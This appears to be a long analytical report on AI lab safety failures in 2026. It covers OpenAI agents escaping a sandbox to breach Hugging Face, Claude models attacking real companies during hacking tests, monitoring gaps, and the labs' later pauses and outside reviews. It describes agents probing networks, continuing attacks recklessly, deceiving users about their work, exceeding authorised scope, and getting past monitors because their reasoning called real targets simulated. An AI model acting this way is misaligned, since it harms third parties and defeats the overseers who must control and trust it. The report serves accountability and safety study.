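The evidence is clearer that OpenAI left out or cut short important steps. It ran the test without monitors that it used elsewhere, and restarted it before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. But the evidence doesn't show that a release date was the reason. Schedule pressure explains the June 27 decision only if the staff on duty thought they couldn't spare the roughly two days that stopping would have taken, or expected to get in trouble for asking to stop. No account of the incident includes either claim.

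The missing steps would probably have made a difference, since a monitor or a longer halt could have at least delayed the July 11 attack. The incident easily meets the fourth test, whether harm followed.

| Evidence | What it mainly supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about monitoring, and the executives' reply | Release pressure, with some overconfidence | Months old by July, and probably about other models |
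| Years of complaints about security | A general preference for speed | Mostly about theft by outsiders |
| "Underestimated" admissions by Brockman and Pachocki | Overconfidence | Made afterwards, and convenient for the company |
| Failure to test the sandbox with OpenAI's own models | Overconfidence | OpenAI was already building a stronger sandbox |
| Decision to continue on June 27 | Overconfidence or haste | Nobody has published the reasons |
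| Restart on July 7 | Poor communication | A deadline could also have played a part |

Release pressure is therefore a plausible contributing cause, but not an established one. The case for overconfidence is stronger because it rests on what OpenAI did as well as on what its leaders said later. The company put models it knew were skilled at hacking into a sandbox it had not tested against them, and did not monitor what they wrote. The emails also strengthen this case, because executives might have assumed in good faith that the monitoring was adequate before the employees' warning, but needed evidence for that belief afterwards.

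OpenAI had not finished reviewing its own processes when it published the technical report in August. A fuller account would be most useful if it included the record of who approved the July 7 restart and why. If that person mentioned a launch date, it would directly link release pressure to the breach. That link would be much harder to make if they wrote only that engineers had fixed the flaw.

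## Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google, 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. If labs with different schedules and reputations made the same mistakes, causes specific to OpenAI explain less of the Hugging Face incident.

The disclosures came close together partly because of when the labs looked for failures. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement on July 21. Its earliest known case dates from January, months before OpenAI's agents first left notes for one another.

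### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its hacking tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all such tests that day and had found three break-ins by the next day. On July 27, it notified Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved, and began contacting the three affected organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

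The first search missed a fourth break-in, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic disclosed it on September 9 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | Date of event | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | January | August | September 9 |
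| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | April to July | July 24 | July 30 |

Anthropic gives no date more precise than April for the earliest of the three July cases. In all four cases, the model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access.

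OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face about a week after its agents got in, whereas Anthropic took at least six months to notice the January break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed anything either. OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic's review, which Anthropic in July called proactive. That description is fair in that no victim had complained.

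The attacks were also much smaller than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and none had to break out of a sandbox. In the most serious known loss of data, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

### Irregular and the open connection

Irregular builds and helps run tests of models' hacking skills. In its July account, Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies, but did not say which one was supposed to close it. Neither company knew it was open until the July review. Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped, which suggests nobody had done so thoroughly.

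Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency" (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Almost everything else known about the misunderstanding comes from Anthropic, which is Irregular's customer and would be a party to any dispute over it. To its credit, Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

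Anthropic had put more work into containment than this failure suggests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team began a company-wide hardening effort in early April, which took priority over other work where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and most work on new features stopped. Since developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had also used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes, which OpenAI did not do before the Hugging Face incident.

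But this work left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. For the tests in question, Anthropic had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare break-ins. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review contained one. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Testing the connection before the first run would have found the fault without anyone reading a transcript.

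Irregular was also involved in a case at Meta. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Because one contractor's mistake can affect several customers, the shared supplier makes the two labs' failures weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem. It doesn't excuse the labs, since either could have checked that its own test was isolated.

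Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The case is better evidence of a weakness in how labs test models if Google set up the isolation itself than if it relied on a contractor, which would make the case more like Anthropic's.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Irregular was not involved, and the institute had given the model internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration. A sealed sandbox would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but some tests require internet access, and their safety also depends on how the model behaves.

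### What Anthropic got wrong the first time

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real, which gave the company "cautious optimism".

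Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew the claim about belief. Staff had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The newest model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because that model continued the attack in most reruns.

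Anthropic said its July analysis was limited by its wish to disclose quickly. This is one of the few cases in which a lab has partly blamed haste for a mistake about safety, although Anthropic was hurrying to warn people, not to sell a product. Publishing within a week was still right, because the affected organisations and other labs needed to know. But Anthropic could have reported what Claude wrote without concluding that Claude believed it.

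The company had also expected too much of its pre-release audits, which did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of being real with signs of being simulated and could not be solved within its permitted scope. When staff built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because its automated tester is designed to provoke misbehaviour.

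Anthropic's monitoring results bear on OpenAI's claim that reading its models' reasoning would have exposed the Hugging Face attack in time. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because it treated the situation as unreal based on the model's written reasoning. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same monitor would have caught the other two July incidents. A monitor that catches agents whose reasoning openly describes an attack may therefore miss an agent whose reasoning wrongly concludes that the attack is harmless. Anthropic's new blocking monitors catch all these behaviours reliably, but the company built them after the incidents.

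### Haste, trust or immature methods

Anthropic's July account of the incidents does not mention a release schedule. All four occurred in tests the company regularly runs before a launch. Opus 4.6 came out on February 5, so the January test took place at most five weeks earlier. This timing is weak evidence of schedule pressure, because pre-release tests usually happen shortly before a release. Nothing public shows that anyone shortened a check of the connection to save time, and the process seems not to have included one.

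Anthropic's model training offers better evidence of haste. By spring 2026, the company was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train, faster than its systems could vet them. Some rewarded cheating or were impossible to solve honestly. In April, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

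In August, Anthropic suspected that such flaws had contributed to the incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, and in simulations that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in these incidents. The September assessment found no single root cause, and milder forms of the biased reasoning did not become more common as Mythos 5's training went on. Haste in training may therefore have contributed to the models' behaviour, but it can't explain the open connection.

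Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 suggests a different commercial pressure. One version's training included early exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. Staff suspected that these exercises made the model lazy, and found the version without them much more usable. That version had slightly worse alignment scores, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, so the company chose it.

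Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of them averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic does not mention a deadline in its account of the choice. The company preferred a more pleasant product and disregarded a small, uncertain warning, which is closer to overconfidence than to haste.

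The best-supported explanation for Anthropic's open connection is that the company trusted a supplier without checking. But immature methods made that trust more dangerous, and OpenAI had some of the same problems. Both companies switched off safeguards for hacking tests without adequate live monitoring, and both gave models tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete as intended. Two of Anthropic's models looked elsewhere after failing to reach their fictional targets.

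These shared weaknesses make it less likely that one company's release schedule was the main reason for poor containment. They explain less about what OpenAI's staff did on June 27 and July 7. Anthropic had no comparable alert, so its record can't show whether its staff would have stopped a test that OpenAI's staff let continue.

### An estimate just below two

Labs also have to estimate how much their models speed up their own research, since faster progress leaves less time to make each new model safe. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

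Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that under the July version of the policy, Anthropic can meet this threshold if it either observes or expects such a pace. The increase must plausibly come from AI, not from more computing power or other resources.

METR, which had access to a private version of the report, published its criticism on November 5 in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

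*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

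The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. This differs from the overconfidence in the Hugging Face incident, because Anthropic was suitably uncertain in private but expressed more certainty in public. METR had reviewed the same section of the previous risk report, from February, and in May it expected Anthropic to revise the public text (METR, 2026).

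METR's estimate is also uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and they attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI.

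On those figures, Anthropic's August sentence could have been literally true even in October. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied the rate by about 1.7. But the threshold depends on whether overall progress has doubled, and a reader of the public report could easily have missed how close it was to doubling.

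Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This was a personal view, and Cotra had not seen the unredacted assessment. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

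According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the exact speed-up was hard to measure. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), said the company broadly agreed with METR's assessment of the acceleration. White defended the removal of confidential evidence from that assessment, saying it protected information that could speed up other developers, but accepted that it made METR's work hard to verify. The letter does not address METR's criticism of the August report.

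## What the labs changed, August to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI did so while repairing faults that the Hugging Face breach had exposed. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to pause, then delayed training its next model in November. No new incident had prompted the delay.

### OpenAI's repairs after the breach

On August 18, Altman announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Some of the work had already resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. The company also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described this as part of a shift of resources towards safety. Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

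OpenAI paused its largest training run to address a fault in training, which had sometimes rewarded the model behind the breach for probing its surroundings. A better sandbox limits the harm such a model can do but doesn't stop it from probing, and a larger run with the same fault could produce a more capable model that does the same. During the pause, OpenAI did smaller runs to see how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

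It also expanded the rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and then stop or ask for clarification, and began building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. An agent trained this way might have given up on ExploitGym's unsolved tasks or ignored the "GO" message. However, small runs don't perfectly predict how large ones will behave, and OpenAI's long-running model had already failed in ways that earlier tests missed.

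The table shows how far OpenAI had got with its main changes by August 26.

| Change | What had gone wrong | Status on August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run | Training had rewarded cheating and probing | In force |
| Reasoning monitors on training and tests of strong models | ExploitGym ran without them | In force |
| Pause after a severe alert unless staff show within 30 minutes that it is false | Staff let the run continue on June 27 | In force |
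| Tighter internet controls for risky work | Agents got online through Artifactory | Some controls built |
| More isolated sandboxes | Agents in separate tests could reach one another | Under way |
| Clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run | Tests resumed on July 7 although leaders did not know about the message board | Under way |
| Automatic shutdown for severe problems | Responders took more than five hours to begin stopping runs on July 19 | Long-term goal |

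The monitoring rule closes the most obvious gap. It covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and all tool use by Astra-class models. Under this rule, ExploitGym could not have run unmonitored in July, whatever the staff in charge thought of the risk.

OpenAI estimated that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they check, so a lab with a fixed supply of chips would have to do about a sixth less of that work to run them. OpenAI was short of chips. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Before the breach, the company had run such monitors on many training runs but not on tests like ExploitGym, so extending them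 despite the shortage is some evidence that its priorities had changed.

### Thirty minutes to show an alarm is false

Under OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts, responders are expected to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They no longer need to show that the run is dangerous before pausing it. This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced on the eve of the Challenger launch, when they were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

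On June 27, on-call staff traced the alert to agents that were scanning the network. They could not have shown that the alert was false, so the rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had classed it as severe. OpenAI also aims for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding suspicious activity. If OpenAI meets both targets, a pause should come within about an hour of detection. In July, agents took almost 13 hours to spread from part of one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers.

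How often research pauses depends on which alerts count as severe. Suppose 20 a week do, and responders clear 15 in time. If each of the other five pauses a research team's work for two hours, the team loses ten hours a week, mostly to false alarms. Researchers would then have good reason to argue for a narrower definition. In October 2002, NASA's managers similarly gave a foam loss a lower classification than earlier ones and kept flying.

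It is also unclear whether the rule covers ordinary security tools. In its August 26 post, OpenAI introduced the rule together with alerts from reasoning monitors, but security tools raised the alerts of June 27 and July 19.

The rule doesn't cover restarts, even though the July 7 restart had the most direct link to the breach. In late August, OpenAI was still working on clearer rules for who could approve a restart. It intended to include them in its incident response plan, along with rules on when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond. The escalation rules matter because the team that saw the message board in May apparently never told the leaders who handled the July outage. A person named to approve restarts can still approve a bad one if nobody tells them about known problems. A better rule would also require that person to explain, before any test resumes, what the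 agents had been doing.

The post sets no deadline for telling victims or the public about future incidents, though slow disclosure was not the main problem in July.

### One Astra released and one held back

OpenAI's Astra models are the best test so far of whether the company will delay a product for safety. On August 7, it paused some work on the first of them because it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* said this may be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over hacking, and that OpenAI still planned to release it.

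GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, no more than five weeks later. The launch implies either that further tests had put the model below Critical or that OpenAI considered its safeguards strong enough for that level. The delay led to better measurement in the first case and better protection in the second, and a short delay can be enough for either. Its length therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI met a standard it had set beforehand, which is what matters.

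In the week before September 28, OpenAI released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026). But in the same week it paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) linked the pause to mounting reports of rogue agents. OpenAI gave no date for resuming training, saying it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

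There is no contradiction if the models on sale were safer than the ones in training. But this was the second such pause in two months, so either the August repairs were not enough or OpenAI had raised its standard since then.

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways:

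- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- It was worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It pressed on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed or cancelled the model. NPR called it a delay, the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a decision not to release it. In the Journal's account, which is the most specific, OpenAI dropped the October launch and turned to making later models safer, which it expected to be even more capable.

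As with GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI planned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before the review had ended, but this time reviewers found a problem and the company gave up the launch. It did so even though the model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The decision counts against the view that OpenAI always puts its release dates first.

Several things made it easier for OpenAI to refuse. It already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, so it still had a product to sell, just as a tested earlier version of GPT-4o had been available as a fallback. Customers would also dislike the faults, since few people want an agent that misreports its work or uses their accounts without asking. The sycophantic update of April 2025 was harder to refuse because users preferred it, and OpenAI launched it. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet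 President Trump, when the company had an unusual amount to gain from looking careful.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the published criteria compare it only with its predecessor. If the predecessor wasn't safe enough, a new model could match it and still pass. NASA accepted increasing O-ring damage in much the same way. A fixed limit, such as a maximum rate of false reports over a set number of tasks, would not change with each release.

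### Calls to slow down together

Leaders at both companies wanted their rivals to slow down too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August that all the frontier AI companies had signed a July letter called Pacing the Frontier. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the phrase to an open letter from lab employees. Who signed matters because employees can press their companies to slow down but can't commit them to it.

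Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued that pacing should mean giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not imposing a fixed delay. This definition is useful because it lets a lab go ahead only once it has met the standard, whether that takes a week or more than six months.

At a staff meeting on or before September 11, Altman raised the idea of OpenAI and rival labs coordinating a voluntary pause, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Siddiqui. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

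Pausing together is attractive because a lab loses much less ground to competitors than it would by pausing alone. Suppose one lab is three months ahead of another. If the leader stops alone for six weeks, it loses about half its lead. If both stop, the leader stays three months ahead and both get six more weeks to test their systems. But each lab would gain by agreeing to stop and then secretly continuing, so the agreement needs a way to check that both have stopped.

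Without an agreement, each company has to decide for itself. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that keeping people in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause", and called for governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

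### Anthropic's November measures

On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its first training pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Amodei announced a different approach in his second essay, published on November 30.

The best-known measure is Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), are to protect the model's files better and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. If progress is unsatisfactory in January, Anthropic will extend the delay.

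The essay passages quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describe two separate decisions. Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It also restricted staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Many news reports treated these decisions as a six-week delay to a release. Johnson, for example, described Anthropic as pausing the release of its latest model and limiting staff use of it.

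The release pause ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date, so it fits Toner's definition better than the training delay does. It also comes when commercial pressure is usually greatest, after a model has been built and while customers are waiting for it. Anthropic held models back until it could improve a safeguard it had found inadequate. This went further than its February policy required, since neither of the two situations in which Anthropic promised a delay depends on misuse filters.

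The restriction on staff addresses a weakness OpenAI discovered earlier in the year, when a long-running model misbehaved after some employees had started using it. Testing models before wide internal use makes such surprises less likely.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as an experiment. Anthropic adopted it in response to the acceleration that METR had measured at the company. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors.

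The company also reassigned staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, had moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. This may help safety reviews more than the six-week delay will, because more reviewers can clear a backlog of models awaiting review, which a single delay would only postpone.

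### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, used its model to estimate how much the six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of more powerful systems. The median estimate was only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*), though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to study the waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

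| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
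| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

The training delay has such a small effect because research continues. Staff can still test ideas on existing models and at smaller scale. The January run can use whatever they learn, so although it starts six weeks late, it should make better use of its computing power. The group estimates that each day of delay to the run postpones dangerous capabilities by about an hour and a half.

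A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and the delays add up. If a lab starts using each model for research two weeks late, it finishes the next model later, then has to wait again before using that one. But staff can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so even a 60-day wait doesn't stop progress for 60 days.

All these figures depend on one group's model, so the agreement between the two analyses is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the uncertainty is high. The group's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it applies to every small improvement from January 2027, and its 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic has adopted its version only as an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier.

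A delay can improve a safety review even if it barely slows the field. In the earlier example, extending the tests from two weeks to eight raises the chance of finding the eight-week fault from 22% to 63%. Customers would benefit from the longer review even if it delayed the first appearance of a dangerous capability by only three days.

The pretraining delay is a less direct example, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The delay's value depends on what Anthropic builds before January. Better protection for the model's files is a good use of the time, because it needs to be ready before training produces anything worth stealing. Improvements to alignment are harder to judge beforehand, and Anthropic may not know whether they worked until training is well under way.

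Slowing the whole field is a much more ambitious aim. Amodei argued in the September essay that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 14-day wait would provide about a tenth of a year of extra time, and a 60-day wait about a third of a year. Lifland thinks that many years are necessary and that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how close researchers are to making very powerful AI reliably safe. Modest delays could matter a great deal if researchers need only a little longer, but if they need a decade, the November measures are useful mainly as practice.

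### Departures, share sales and doubts about the pauses

Other changes at OpenAI in the same period point away from caution. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach, but OpenAI denies this. That team had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a week. If OpenAI moved its members to other groups, the tests may have continued, but outsiders would find it harder to tell who was responsible for judging the results. OpenAI could clear this up by naming the group that evaluated the Astra models and the executive it reports to. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that people at the company were still running safety tests in September and could persuade its leaders to act on the results.

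By mid-August, several senior people had left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had defended the short tests of o3; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, formerly head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Their reasons are not public, so the departures are weak evidence about any particular decision. But OpenAI lost their experience while it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios. The rewrite could tighten or loosen the rules. Parts of the old version need replacing, since experts could not agree whether the models that broke into Hugging Face had reached its Critical level.

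Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right about the researchers, the pause also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because losing them would have put it behind its competitors.

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, 18% more than in the first, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some shareholders were disappointed, because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter. A planned share sale makes both lost revenue and another public incident more damaging, so it gives a company a reason to hurry and a reason to be careful. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

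Anthropic's share sale came first, raising $81 billion, and trading began on November 19, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss. They may have admired the caution or thought six weeks would make little difference. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic.

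Days before Anthropic's share sale, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that improve their successors. These protests came before Amodei announced the new measures, and they are evidence of lost trust.

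Others doubted that the labs had really paused. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. In August, some people had wondered whether labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Records made before the announcement could settle the question at either company. A schedule showing that Anthropic had reserved chips for a November run, along with a record of what it did with them afterwards, would be strong evidence that it gave something up. METR's staff, who now have employee-like access at Anthropic, are well placed to ask for these records.

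## Checks from outside the labs

OpenAI wrote the fullest public account of the Hugging Face breach, but it also let three outside researchers study part of what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026.

### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry had to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so in practice the inquiry covered about a week. It left out the earlier trouble in training runs, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

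OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR could describe the terms of the inquiry and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the inquiry's conclusions. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30.

Critics thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. The investigators could not test how the research model behind most of the attack would have behaved in slightly different conditions, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. The June 27 alert fell within the inquiry's dates, but its questions did not cover why staff let the run continue.

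Critics also questioned how independent an inquiry can be if the investigators need the lab's goodwill to be invited back. METR acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging labs from calling in outsiders, and that this "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The three investigators also had only six days to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, or about 72 per person per day. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR described as "often-unreliable". Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One of them described another agent's deceptive submission to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the submission was malicious. The investigators found no evidence that the model had done this on purpose, but a model from another developer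 would have been less likely to miss the same things as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even so, the investigators corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' goals. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. This suggests that OpenAI wanted more than a favourable quotation.

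### What a fuller investigation would need

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations on July 28, the day before the first visit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Under the proposal, labs would keep a systematic record of incidents in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, an investigation of the worst ones.

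These investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the lab's planned fixes would remove it. This would require much more access than OpenAI gave the three researchers.

| Access METR proposes | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
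|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | No access to the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to see what changes | Training was out of scope |

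A full investigation of one incident could take weeks or months. By May, METR had documented 44 incidents at several companies. At six weeks each, one team would need about five years to investigate them all, so someone has to choose which ones to investigate. If a lab chooses, it can leave out the most embarrassing cases.

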